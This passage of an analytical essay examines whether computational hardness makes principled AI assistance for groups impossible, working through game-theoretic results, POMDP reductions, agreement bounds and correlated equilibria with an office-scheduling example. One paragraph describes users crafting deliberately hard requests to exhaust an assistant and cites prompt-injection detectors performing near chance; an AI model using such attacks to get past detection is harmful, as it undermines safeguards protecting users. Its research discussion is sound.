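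The argument therefore depends on the second premise. People have to bring hard games, not just games from a class that contains hard ones, and only evidence about actual groups can show whether they do. With one human, the actual goals can be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. The building world in *AssistanceZero* is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells with ten types of block, so $10^{1100}$ arrangements are possible, but the goals are houses, and there are only about $10^{400}$ of them. Because houses have structure, the assistant can infer much of the rest of a house from what the person has already built.

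### Size and accuracy

Complexity classes describe how running time grows with the size of the problem, so they are a poor guide to how hard a particular game is to solve. Take a game in which Ana and Ben each choose once and know all the payoffs. One crude way to find an exact equilibrium is to pair each set of actions Ana might play with positive probability with each such set for Ben, and solve a linear program, a kind of problem with fast algorithms, for every pair. With five actions each, there are 961 pairs. With ten there are about a million, which a laptop can easily handle, and with 50 there are about $10^{30}$. Finding an exact equilibrium in such games is PPAD-complete, but that has no practical effect on the smaller ones.

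Better growth rates can be just as uninformative. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted by algorithms whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential $c^n$ with $c > 1$, such as the one in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm differs from exhaustive search only on inputs with at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses, so it changes nothing for any input that fits into a computer's memory. The refutation does change the theory, as Szeider points out, because every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has lost its support.

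The required accuracy also matters because a rough answer can be easy to find even when an exact one is hard, as in the tiling game. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to decide how accurate a principled assistant must be and use the theorem for that accuracy.

### Whether "principled" means solving the game

*The Unverifiability of AGI Alignment* uses an 8 × 8 chessboard to illustrate how a finite problem can still be too hard to solve. Chess also shows what is wrong with the first premise. Nobody has solved the game, but programs beat every human player at it, and they would count as failures if solving the game were the only acceptable standard.

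Still, a strong player isn't necessarily a principled one. Chess programs come with no guarantee about any particular position, and people who share an assistant may want such a guarantee. It doesn't have to concern the best plan or an equilibrium. Suppose the assistant always gives half of Thursday to the pitch and half to the audit. Ana and Ben each get 0.4, and neither can gain by exaggerating, because the assistant ignores what they report. This rule takes almost no computation, but it works poorly in other weeks. If the client postpones, half the day goes to a pitch that nobody needs yet.

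Rejecting the first premise doesn't settle much by itself. If an efficient assistant can offer a guarantee, we still need to know how good that guarantee can be. An equilibrium may also be the wrong target, since Ana and Ben probably wouldn't follow one that no computer can find.

### A promise made in advance

The argument is much harder to dismiss when it is about what a designer can promise. Suppose a company wants to guarantee, before releasing an assistant, that the assistant will always find the best plan or an equilibrium within a reasonable time. The company's customers choose the games, and some of them may profit from choosing hard ones.

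Suppose the assistant falls back on last month's timetable whenever it runs out of time, and that timetable suits Ana. She could add dozens of conditional requests until the assistant gives up. Cryptography suggests a systematic way to do this, because it relies on problems that are easy to generate but hard to solve, such as factoring the product of two large primes. Bitansky and colleagues link problems of this kind to PPAD, so in principle a user could turn one into a game whose equilibria are hard to find. The rarity of such games wouldn't protect the company, because Ana would be choosing hers on purpose.

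Screening out hostile requests may not work either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's finding that classifiers built to detect prompt injection performed near chance on attacks that manipulate context. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. A request designed to waste the assistant's time is a different kind of attack, but it could be just as hard to detect.

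This version of the argument is sound. No efficient assistant can keep a promise that covers a whole hard class of games. But the company can promise less. It can limit how many people and requests the assistant handles at once, or accept requests only in a form that keeps the game easy to solve. It can also choose a fallback that nobody would want to trigger on purpose.

Another option is for the assistant to check each answer instead of promising one in advance. In a single-round game with known payoffs, checking an equilibrium is easy. The assistant works out what each person would get from every alternative action and sees whether anyone would do better by switching. It could then truthfully tell Ana and Ben that a particular proposal is an equilibrium, even if it couldn't have promised to find one. Checking is harder with private observations and many steps. To find out whether Ana could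 do better against everyone else's fixed plans, the assistant has to solve a POMDP. To show that a team's plan is the best one, it has to show that no better plan exists.

### The same argument against helping one person

If hard instances were enough to make principled assistance impossible, it would be impossible even for an assistant that serves only Ana. An assistance game with one human reduces to a POMDP, and planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Assuming P ≠ PSPACE, the second premise can therefore refer to one person instead of a group without changing the rest of the argument.

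According to *AssistanceZero*, researchers largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings, partly because they considered planning under uncertainty intractable. Earlier studies had considered fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant in *AssistanceZero* handled vastly more, and people who built houses with its help needed significantly fewer actions than people who built alone.

The argument would also rule out principled help with much simpler tasks, such as planning Ana's visits to her clients. Computational Complexity describes finding the shortest tour through a list of cities as one of tens of thousands of equivalent hard problems. But with ten clients, there are 1,814,400 possible round trips from the office, and a computer can compare them all in seconds.

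Defenders of the argument can accept the consequence that help for one person isn't principled either. *AssistanceZero* doesn't refute them, because its assistant comes with no guarantee of being close to the best policy. But then their conclusion is no longer specific to groups, and it applies to a great deal of help that people find satisfactory. Defenders can instead reply that groups are harder. This is true in the worst case, where the proof that team planning is hard doesn't depend on any conjecture, so the success with one human doesn't automatically carry over to groups. That success still shows that worst-case hardness alone isn't enough to establish that useful assistance is impossible.

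### Nayebi's bounds on reaching agreement

The published result closest to the reconstructed argument concerns communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much a group of people and AI systems must tell each other before they agree on what they value. (An earlier version appeared in 2025 as *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*.)

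There are $N$ agents, human or artificial, and $M$ objectives. Each objective $f_j$ gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1, and there are at most $D$ states per objective. The agents start with their own priors, meaning the probabilities they assign to the states, and with private knowledge that lets them exclude some states. They announce what score they expect and revise their beliefs after hearing the others. Agents $i$ and $k$ agree on objective $j$ if, with probability above $1-\delta$,

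$$\left|\,E_i[f_j] - E_k[f_j]\,\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

The group has reached agreement when this holds for every pair of agents and every objective.

In the office, the agents are Ana, Ben and the assistant, and the two objectives could be the success of the pitch and of the audit. If 20 yes-or-no facts matter, there are $2^{20}$ states, about a million. When Ana hears that the client may postpone, she expects less from a day spent on the pitch. When she announces her new expectation, the others revise theirs.

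Nayebi proves that agreement is always possible for ideal reasoners, after at most

$$O\!\left(M N^2 D + \frac{M^3 N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right)$$

messages. The first term is the cost of arriving at a common prior, which takes about $N^2D$ messages per objective. The second is the cost of talking until expectations are close enough. Here Nayebi uses an earlier result by Aaronson, which gives about $N^3/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ messages if the agents can only pass messages around a ring. To keep the total risk of failure below $\delta$, each pair may fail with probability at most $\delta/N^2$, which multiplies the cost by $N^4$. Dividing the permitted failure among $M$ objectives adds a factor of $M^2$, and handling the objectives one by one adds another factor of $M$.

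Nayebi also proves that, for some objectives and priors, every protocol needs at least on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. The lower bound is higher for protocols that first build a common prior and in which no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a constant factor. This higher bound depends on $\nu$, a measure of how far apart the priors are. The table below uses $M = 2$, $D = 2^{20}$, $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and $\nu = 0.5$. It sets the unknown constants to 1, so it shows how the bounds grow but doesn't predict the length of actual conversations.

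| Bound | Formula | 3 agents | 30 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for any protocol | $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 60 bits | 6,000 bits |
| Minimum for the gradual protocols | $MN^2[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)]$ | 9.4 million bits | 940 million bits |
| Always enough | $MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ | 190 million messages | $1.7 \times 10^{15}$ messages |

Nayebi describes the last two bounds as closely matching, up to polynomial terms. For 30 agents, those terms make a difference of six orders of magnitude.

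All three formulas are polynomial in $M$, $N$ and $D$, so adding people does not by itself make agreement intractable. It can become intractable when $M$ or $D$ grows exponentially. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, $D$, and a group that needed a separate objective for every state would have as many objectives, $M$, as states. Nayebi's claim that aligning AI with "all human values" is intractable rests on this growth. It is also a worst-case claim, because the lower bounds hold for specially constructed objectives and priors.

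Nayebi's time bound is much worse for agents with limited computing power, which have to estimate each other's expectations by sampling. It is exponential in $D$, $N$ and $M$. In one example, two agents have a common prior and one objective, and the tolerance is so loose that expectations of 0.3 and 0.8 count as agreement. If the agents must also be hard to tell apart from ideal reasoners, the bound is about $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations. But this is an upper bound for one protocol, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

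A separate lower bound does show that, in the worst case, any protocol of this type needs exponentially many samples. If two agents' priors differ only in a state with a probability of about $e^{-D}$, the agents need about $e^D$ samples to notice. Priors that close give almost the same expected score for any objective, so Ana and Ben could safely ignore the difference. But it matters in the case Nayebi has in mind, where rare states are dangerous.

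One objection is that neither people nor AI systems reason like Nayebi's ideal agents. Nayebi replies that if agreement is inefficient even for perfect reasoners who never lie, then noise, limited computing power and strategic behaviour can only make it less efficient. In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi drew the principle that designers should avoid in practice whatever is already inefficient in the ideal case. The reply works if real groups face the same range of problems as the ideal ones, but if they face only an easier subset, they can reach agreement more efficiently than ideal agents do in the worst case.

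Nayebi calls alignment "tractable in principle" rather than impossible, provided that designers keep the number of objectives small and use the structure of the task. The paper recommends agreeing on a short list of values and concentrating oversight on the states where mistakes are most dangerous.

These bounds count messages and don't measure how hard it is to find an equilibrium. The lower bounds assume agents with unlimited computing power, so they would hold even if someone found fast algorithms for every problem in PPAD or PSPACE. Conversely, two people who know every payoff in their game have no information left to exchange, but computing a Nash equilibrium for them is still PPAD-complete. Agreement in Nayebi's sense also doesn't remove a conflict of interest. Ana and Ben could agree exactly on how much each plan would help the pitch and the audit, and still disagree about which should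 get Thursday.

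## Proofs about restricted games: when structure removes the hardness

An assistance game with one human avoids the NEXP-hardness of team planning because the human's only private information is her goal, which never changes. Other restricted games are easier for other reasons. Ana and Ben's office has some, but not all, of the features that make these games easier.

### The coordinator

Suppose Ana works alone with the assistant, and only she knows her goal $\theta$. Imagine a coordinator who sees only what both of them see, which is the state of the week and both players' actions. At every step, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives Ana a rule $\delta$, which lists one action for each goal she might have. Ana then takes the action listed for her actual goal.

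Everyone knows the rule, so her action is evidence. If the coordinator gave goal $\theta$ the probability $b(\theta)$ and Ana then takes action $a^H$, the new probability is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta)=a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta')=a^H]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, the coordinator drops every goal for which the rule prescribes a different action. The expected reward for the step is $\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,R(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)$. The coordinator is therefore a single decision-maker with a partial view, which makes this a POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, so 1,000 states of the week and ten goals give 10,000 hidden states.

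The coordinator doesn't have to exist, because Ana and the assistant see everything it would see. If they agree on a plan in advance, each can work out the coordinator's instructions alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the POMDP can match the expected reward of any pair of strategies in the game. This also means the assistant needs to remember only the current state and its belief about the goal, not the full history.

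Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis devised the construction for teams in general, but it usually doesn't make the problem easier to solve. If Ana makes a new private observation at every step, her rule needs an entry for every sequence of observations she might have made so far, so it grows exponentially with the number of steps. But in the one-human game with ten goals, the rule has ten entries at every step.

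If a rule has ten entries and Ana and the assistant have four actions each, the coordinator chooses among $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ rules for Ana and four actions for the assistant, or 4,194,304 combinations per step. A computer can try them one at a time and reuse the same memory, which keeps the problem within PSPACE, but the running time still grows exponentially with the number of goals.

### Using what Ana knows

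Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this computation. They noticed that Ana knows everything relevant, including her goal. If she also knows how the assistant would respond to each of her actions, she can find the best action for her goal without considering what she would do if she had a different goal.

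Let $\sigma$ be a plan for the assistant, consisting of an action $a^R$ now and a follow-up plan $v(a^H)$ for each action Ana might take. If her goal is $\theta$, the plan's value in state $s$ is

$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H)}(s',\theta),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The maximum replaces the search over rules. For each plan and state, the computer compares four actions for each of ten goals, which takes 40 evaluations instead of a million rules. The coordinator's 4,194,304 choices per step shrink to the assistant's four actions, and the solution is still optimal.

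Malik and colleagues tested the method on a cooking task, in which a robot helps a human without knowing which recipe she wants. With two ingredients, the exact methods took the following times:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory (16 GB) | 0.31 seconds |

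With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish within two hours, and the modified one took five seconds. An approximate version handled a task with about $10^{10}$ states.

The number of possible plans for the assistant still grows rapidly with the number of steps. If each side has four actions, the assistant has four plans for the last step, $4 \times 4^4 = 1{,}024$ for the last two, and about 4.4 trillion for the last three, unless the method discards inferior plans along the way.

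The human also has to follow her strategy. In one solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and waits if she wants a sandwich, because adding any ingredient might confuse the robot. In simulations with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the human taught in this way. When she acted as if the robot weren't there, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40% if she made mistakes. Computing the best pair of strategies doesn't ensure that a real person like Ana will follow hers, even though she and the assistant want the same thing.

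*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) takes a further shortcut by treating the goal as uncertain for one step and known afterwards, so the later steps form an ordinary MDP for each goal. This is exact if both players can independently arrive at the same unambiguous match between goals and actions, because Ana's first action then reveals her goal. Four actions can distinguish at most four goals, so with ten goals the shortcut is only an optimistic approximation.

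### Help that Ana can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli's *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* removes the game altogether by assuming that the human follows a fixed pattern of behaviour that depends on her goal. The assistant watches her and tries to help. Finding its best plan is still PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable outcome. Predictable outcomes make ordinary POMDPs only NP-complete, but here the human's random choices still add uncertainty. Fern and Tadepalli call the hard instances in their proof "quite pathological", because the human's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help.

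They then restrict the assistant to preparing one action for Ana, such as opening a folder, before each action she takes. If she considers the prepared action good, she takes it and the assistant scores 1. Otherwise she ignores it without penalty. Finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even here, but there is a strong guarantee for a simple rule, which is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their initial probabilities.

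Every refusal then removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the offer suited goals with at least half the weight, the refusal rules out all of them. If it suited less than half, the action Ana took instead must also have suited less than half, because otherwise the assistant would have offered it. Only goals that suit her action remain, so at least half the weight is again removed. If Ana's goal had initial probability $p$, she therefore refuses at most $\log_2(1/p)$ offers. With ten equally likely goals, the limit is three refusals, however long the week lasts. With $10^{400}$ equally likely goals, as many as there are houses in *AssistanceZero*, it would be 1,328.

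The average number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, a standard measure of uncertainty. Fern and Tadepalli also describe cases in which any assistant must expect at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ refusals, where $n$ is the number of goals, so the simple rule's guarantee is close to the best possible. The assistant can achieve this guarantee without solving the PSPACE-complete problem.

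The result extends to two people if helping one doesn't leave the other worse off. The assistant can then run the rule separately for Ana and Ben, and if each has ten equally likely goals, it will make at most six bad offers in total. This could work for drafts and reminders, but not for Thursday's timetable, because any hour spent on the pitch is taken from the audit.

### A guarantee of 63 percent

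Ana may have to signal what she wants through her actions, and a bad signal can greatly reduce the reward. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study this situation over many short rounds. In each round, Ana has a new goal and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward between 0 and 1. If Ana and the assistant each have four actions and there are ten possible goals, there are $4^{10} \times 4^4$, or about 268 million, pairs of strategies.

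An assistant's strategy is a menu with one response for each of Ana's actions. Since Ana knows her goal, she can pick the best entry herself. The value of a menu $S$ under goal $\theta$ is therefore

$$V_\theta(S) = \max_{(a^H,a^R)\in S} r(a^H,a^R;\theta).$$

This leaves only the menus to search. There are 256 here, but their number grows exponentially with the number of Ana's actions.

The search is easier than it looks because menus have diminishing returns. An extra entry never makes a menu worse, and it improves a long menu by no more than it would improve a shorter one contained in it. Functions with the second property are called submodular. The rule that each action gets only one response is a partition matroid, a type of constraint that efficient methods can handle. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use such a method to guarantee at least $1-1/e$, or about 63.2%, of the best joint strategy's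 reward, minus a shortfall during learning. The total shortfall after $T$ rounds is on the order of $T^{3/4}$, so the average per round shrinks towards zero. If Ana and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the total is only on the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

Ana's goals may change from round to round, but not in response to what the pair has done. In some games where she has four actions and more than four goals, an adversary who chose each goal after seeing past play could make them lose at least 0.3 per round on average, no matter how they learn.

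Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63.2% in every game. The proof uses games in which Ana's action only sends a signal. Suppose she has two signals and six equally likely goals, and the assistant can choose from three packs of documents. Pack A suits goals 1, 2 and 3, pack B suits 4, 5 and 6, and pack C suits 2, 3, 4 and 5. The best menu is A and B, which together suit every goal. An assistant that starts with C because it suits the most goals can then cover only five of the six.

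Choosing a few packs that together suit as many goals as possible is the maximum coverage problem. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than $1-1/e$ of the best coverage is NP-hard. Optimal assistance is therefore hard to approximate beyond this ratio, even with one human, no conflict and a single exchange. Adding Ben can't remove the hardness, since he might be a person whom nothing affects. For learning over many rounds, the result assumes RP ≠ NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms solve quickly.

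Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens if a goal persists over a long interaction, or if the assistant has private information too.

### Adding Ben

If Ben has four actions and ten possible goals of his own, the coordinator chooses a rule for each person and an action for the assistant, so it has $4^{10} \times 4^{10} \times 4$, or about $4.4 \times 10^{12}$, choices per step. Each additional colleague like Ben multiplies this number by about a million.

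The reduction still works as long as Ana, Ben and the assistant share one reward, everybody sees the state and all actions, and the only secrets are the two goals. A fixed fact, such as Ana's rumour about the client, can count as part of her goal. The number of hidden states grows from ten times to 100 times the number of states of the week. A computer can again try the rules one at a time, so the problem stays in PSPACE, whereas team planning in general is NEXP-complete. If Ana and Ben keep receiving private news, their rules again need an entry for every history, and the advantage disappears.

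The shortcut by Malik and colleagues doesn't carry over directly, because Ana no longer knows everything. Her best action depends on Ben's goal and the rule he follows, and his depends on hers in the same way, so the coordinator has to choose their rules together. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) proved that choosing the best pair of rules is NP-hard for two players, even for a single step.

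Different interests are a more serious obstacle. A coordinator that maximizes total value on Thursday would tell Ana and Ben to report honestly and then choose the half-day plan. But Ana still gains by exaggerating, and if she does, the coordinator's belief becomes wrong because it treats her report as honest. The POMDP still describes the best outcome that obedient people could reach, but people with different interests need a reason to obey, and giving them one changes the coordinator's problem.

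### Separate work and shared news

Planning for a team can also avoid NEXP-hardness if the members' work barely interacts. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* considers teams in which neither member's actions or observations affect the other's situation, though the reward may depend on both, and in which their combined observations reveal the full state. Each member then knows their own part of the state exactly, and their earlier observations don't help them predict the other's part, so a plan needs only one action for each local state at each step. With ten local states and ten steps, that is at most 100 entries, whereas a plan based on whole histories would need about 1.1 billion.

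Plans this short are quick to check, so the problem is in NP, but it is still NP-complete because the members have to choose plans that fit together. It can be solved in polynomial time in a special case where two robots have one meeting point, every move carries the same penalty, and each robot can plan its own lowest-penalty route. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* leaves open whether independence helps if the team's combined observations don't reveal the full state.

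Ana and Ben don't meet the independence condition because each needs the other's help. They could instead share what they know. If messages carry no penalty and reveal the full state, a team with a shared reward can plan in polynomial time. If sending messages reduces the reward, the team has to plan what to say and when, and *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* shows that allowing such messages doesn't reduce the worst-case complexity of any class it considers.

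Liu and Zhang study news that arrives after a short delay. In one of their settings, everyone shares all observations and actions one step later. In another, one player's observations reach the other at once, while news in the opposite direction takes several steps. The observations must also be informative. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two beliefs about the state, and let $\mathbb{O}^\top b$ and $\mathbb{O}^\top b'$ be the probabilities they assign to the possible observations. Liu and Zhang require

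$$\lVert \mathbb{O}^\top b - \mathbb{O}^\top b' \rVert_1 \ge \gamma\,\lVert b-b' \rVert_1$$

for some $\gamma > 0$, so people with different beliefs must also expect different observations. (This $\gamma$ isn't the discount factor.) A sensor that shows the true state with probability $\gamma$ and a random one otherwise meets the condition. When observations are informative, old news soon loses its value, and the algorithm can plan from a short window of recent shared history.

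Both conditions are necessary. Liu and Zhang prove that with only one of them, finding an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, even if the players have identical or exactly opposed interests. With both, they give an algorithm that also learns the game from experience. Its running time is at most

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\varepsilon}}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $A$ and $O$ count the combinations of actions and observations, $S$ the states and $H$ the steps. The permitted error is $\varepsilon$, the probability of failure is $\delta$, and $C$ is an unspecified constant. This is quasipolynomial, a great improvement on the general case, but it isn't a practical promise. Take 125 combinations of actions, eight of observations, 1,000 states, ten steps, an error of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.5$. With $C = 1$, the first factor is about $10^{686}$. Even with $\gamma = 1$ it is about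 $10^{41}$. Actual runs may be much faster, since this is only an upper bound.

The algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium only for players with identical or exactly opposed interests. For other players, including Ana and Ben, it finds a correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint recommendations that nobody gains by disobeying. Finding a team's best plan requires more structure, because choosing the rules is otherwise NP-hard. One sufficient structure is a chain in which each member knows everything the previous one knows.

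Hidden goals don't fit these conditions. Liu and Zhang's method uses the shared record to infer the state and people's remaining secrets, and that inference must not depend on the strategies people have been using. This works for an observation that becomes public a step later. But if Ana never reveals her goal, what her choice of the pitch implies about it depends on whether she is honest or exaggerates. The coordinator reduction can handle fixed secret goals, but not the growing stock of private news that Liu and Zhang's method can handle.

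### Conflict over a fixed total

Some games are easy to solve even though the players have opposed interests. A polymatrix game combines separate two-player games. *Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) shows that if all players' payoffs in such a game always add up to zero, a linear program finds a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time, however many players there are.

Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s strategy and $w_i$ a number at least as large as the payoff from each of that player's actions:

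$$\text{minimize } \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to } w_i \ge u_i(a, x_{-i}) \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } a.$$

The constraints are linear because payoffs from the pairwise games add up. The $w_i$ can't sum to less than zero, since each is at least the player's actual payoff and the actual payoffs sum to zero. At a Nash equilibrium, the sum can be zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero, every player gets as much as their best action would give them, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium.

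Departments that divide a fixed budget through separate bilateral deals could be in such a game, because the payoffs can add up to any constant, not only zero. Ana and Ben aren't, because splitting Thursday is worth 0.8 in total and spending the full day on either task is worth 0.6. If the total were always the same, an assistant that maximizes it would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so this restriction removes most of the reason for having the assistant along with the hardness.

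### Are typical games easy?

None of these classes fits Ana and Ben's game exactly, but it might still be easy if most games are. The evidence on that is mixed for games in which two players each choose once.

Suppose each player has $n$ actions and every payoff is an independent random number. A pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium if each action is the best response to the other, which happens with probability $1/n^2$. There are $n^2$ pairs, so there is on average one equilibrium without randomization. Many games have no such equilibrium, but Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) proved in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player uses only two actions. Trying every choice of two actions per player takes polynomial time. With 50 actions each, there are about 1.5 million such choices, compared with about $10^{30}$ if players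 may mix any number of actions.

But payoffs in an office aren't random. If Ana likes spending a full day on the pitch, she probably likes spending most of a day on it too. Smoothed analysis is a stricter test. An adversary picks the game, and small random noise then changes every payoff. If a game's hardness depended on a rare coincidence of payoffs, the noise would usually remove it. Spielman and Teng devised this kind of analysis to explain why a standard method for linear programs is fast in practice even though it is very slow in the worst case.

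Adding small random noise to a game's payoffs doesn't remove the hardness of finding a Nash equilibrium. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the problem stays hard when the noise shrinks as an inverse power of the game's size, unless randomized algorithms can solve every problem in PPAD quickly. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-Player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) extended this to noise of a fixed size, which doesn't shrink as games grow. So games close to a hard one are mostly hard too, and small errors in describing a hard game won't make it easy. The result doesn't show how often people bring such games to an assistant.

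The hardness also matters less if Ana and Ben accept an approximate equilibrium. The result for noise of a fixed size concerns equilibria that are much more precise than the noise, and finding an approximate equilibrium with a fixed error takes only quasipolynomial time. Suppose the assistant's estimates of their payoffs may be wrong by 0.05. Even at an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, one of them could still gain 0.1 in the real game by switching strategies, so an exact solution would help them little.

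### An assistant that reads every message

An assistant often sees more than any of the people it works for, because they all write to it. But its knowledge helps Ana and Ben only if it acts on what it knows or passes it on, so reading alone doesn't remove the hardness.

If it forwards everything promptly, it meets some of the conditions above:

| Condition | Does the office meet it? |
|---|---|
| Everyone soon has the same facts | Yes, for facts that somebody writes down |
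| Observations are informative about the state | Only if the messages are accurate and cover what matters |
| The only secrets are fixed, and all actions are visible | Yes, if the calendar shows what everyone does and no news stays private |
| Each person's work develops independently | No, since Ana and Ben need each other's help |
| People can ignore the assistant's help at no cost | Yes for drafts and reminders, no for the timetable |
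| Everyone has the same reward | No |
| Total payoffs are constant | No |

Confidentiality limits the first condition, because Ana may have promised not to repeat the rumour about the client. If the assistant keeps her secret, it knows more than Ben does, but Ana and Ben each know something the other doesn't, so they don't form the chain that would make the best team plan easier to find.

Forwarding messages also can't give Ana and Ben the same reward, and it may make their messages less reliable. If Ben reports the auditor's deadline accurately, he helps the assistant plan the week, but he might get less of Ana's time. Once he knows that the assistant will use his report to set the timetable, he may say the deadline is a day earlier than it is.

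## Proofs about other solution concepts: correlated play and mediators

An assistant that talks to both Ana and Ben can draw a plan at random and tell each of them only their own part. If neither can gain by ignoring this advice when the other follows it, the distribution the assistant draws from is a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. When the payoffs are written out in a table, an algorithm can find a correlated equilibrium in polynomial time, even though finding a Nash equilibrium of the same game is PPAD-complete.

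### Yield or insist

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the company's only analyst on Friday, and each decides separately whether to yield or insist. If both yield, they share the analyst. If both insist, their manager sends the analyst elsewhere. The table gives Ana's payoff first.

| | Ben yields | Ben insists |
|---|---|---|
| Ana yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ana insists | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one person insists and the other yields. In the third, each yields with a probability $p$ that makes the other indifferent between yielding and insisting, so $6p + 2(1-p) = 7p$. This gives $p = 2/3$ and an expected payoff of 4.67 each. Both insist in one week out of nine on average.

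Now suppose the assistant chooses its advice by lottery. With probability 1/2 it advises both to yield, with probability 1/4 it advises only Ana to yield, and with probability 1/4 it advises only Ben to yield. If it advises Ana to insist, she knows that Ben will yield, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get 6 by yielding. If it advises her to yield, the probability that Ben will yield too is $\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/4} = 2/3$. Obeying is then worth $6 \cdot \frac{2}{3} + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{3} = 4.67$ and insisting is worth $7 \cdot \frac{2}{3} = 4.67$, so she gains nothing by disobeying. Each person's expected payoff over the whole lottery is 5.25.

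The lottery works only if the advice stays private. If Ana knew that Ben had been told to yield, she would insist. A public coin toss that decides who gets to insist is also stable, but it gives each of them only 4.5.

### Why a linear program is enough

Let $\mu(a,b)$ be the probability that the assistant recommends $a$ to Ana and $b$ to Ben. Ana obeys if, for every recommendation $a$ and every alternative $a'$,

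$$\sum_b \mu(a,b)\,\big[u_A(a,b) - u_A(a',b)\big] \ge 0,$$

where $u_A$ is her payoff. For the advice to yield, this becomes $\mu(Y,Y)(6-7) + \mu(Y,I)(2-0) \ge 0$, so $\mu(Y,Y) \le 2\mu(Y,I)$. Ben's constraint is $\mu(Y,Y) \le 2\mu(I,Y)$. Adding the two shows that both can yield at most half the time, and therefore that no correlated equilibrium gives the pair a higher total than 10.5.

This is a linear program, because the payoffs are known numbers and the unknown probabilities appear only in sums. If Ana and Ben have 50 actions each, it has 2,500 unknowns and 4,900 obedience constraints, which ordinary software can handle. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy $\mu(a,b) = x(a)\,y(b)$, because they choose independently, and this product of unknowns makes the problem non-linear.

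Any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. But mixing the two Nash equilibria in which one person insists gives the public coin toss, which isn't a Nash equilibrium because Ana and Ben can't reproduce it by choosing independently. Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* that the usual techniques for proving PPAD-hardness don't work when every mixture of equilibria is itself an equilibrium.

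An assistant can also use the linear program to maximize total value, or the smaller of the two expected payoffs, with little extra computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium that guarantees each person a stated payoff is NP-complete, but finding such a correlated equilibrium takes only polynomial time in the size of the payoff table. However, the table grows exponentially with the number of people. For many games with shorter descriptions, efficient methods can find some correlated equilibrium if each person has few actions.

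But under the best lottery, Ana is exactly indifferent between obeying and insisting when the assistant advises her to yield, so she will disobey if insisting alone is worth 7.1 to her rather than 7. The assistant can leave a margin for error by advising both people to yield 40% of the time and each of them alone 30% of the time. Obeying the advice to yield is then worth 4.29 to Ana and insisting 4.00, while the expected payoff falls from 5.25 to 5.10.

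A coarse correlated equilibrium is generally a weaker requirement than a correlated equilibrium, because Ana has to decide whether to follow the lottery before she hears any advice, and if she opts out, she must commit to one action. With two actions per person, the two requirements are equivalent, since switching to "always insist" changes what Ana does only in the weeks when she would have heard "yield". With three or more actions, a lottery can be a coarse correlated equilibrium even if Ana would gain by disobeying one particular piece of advice.

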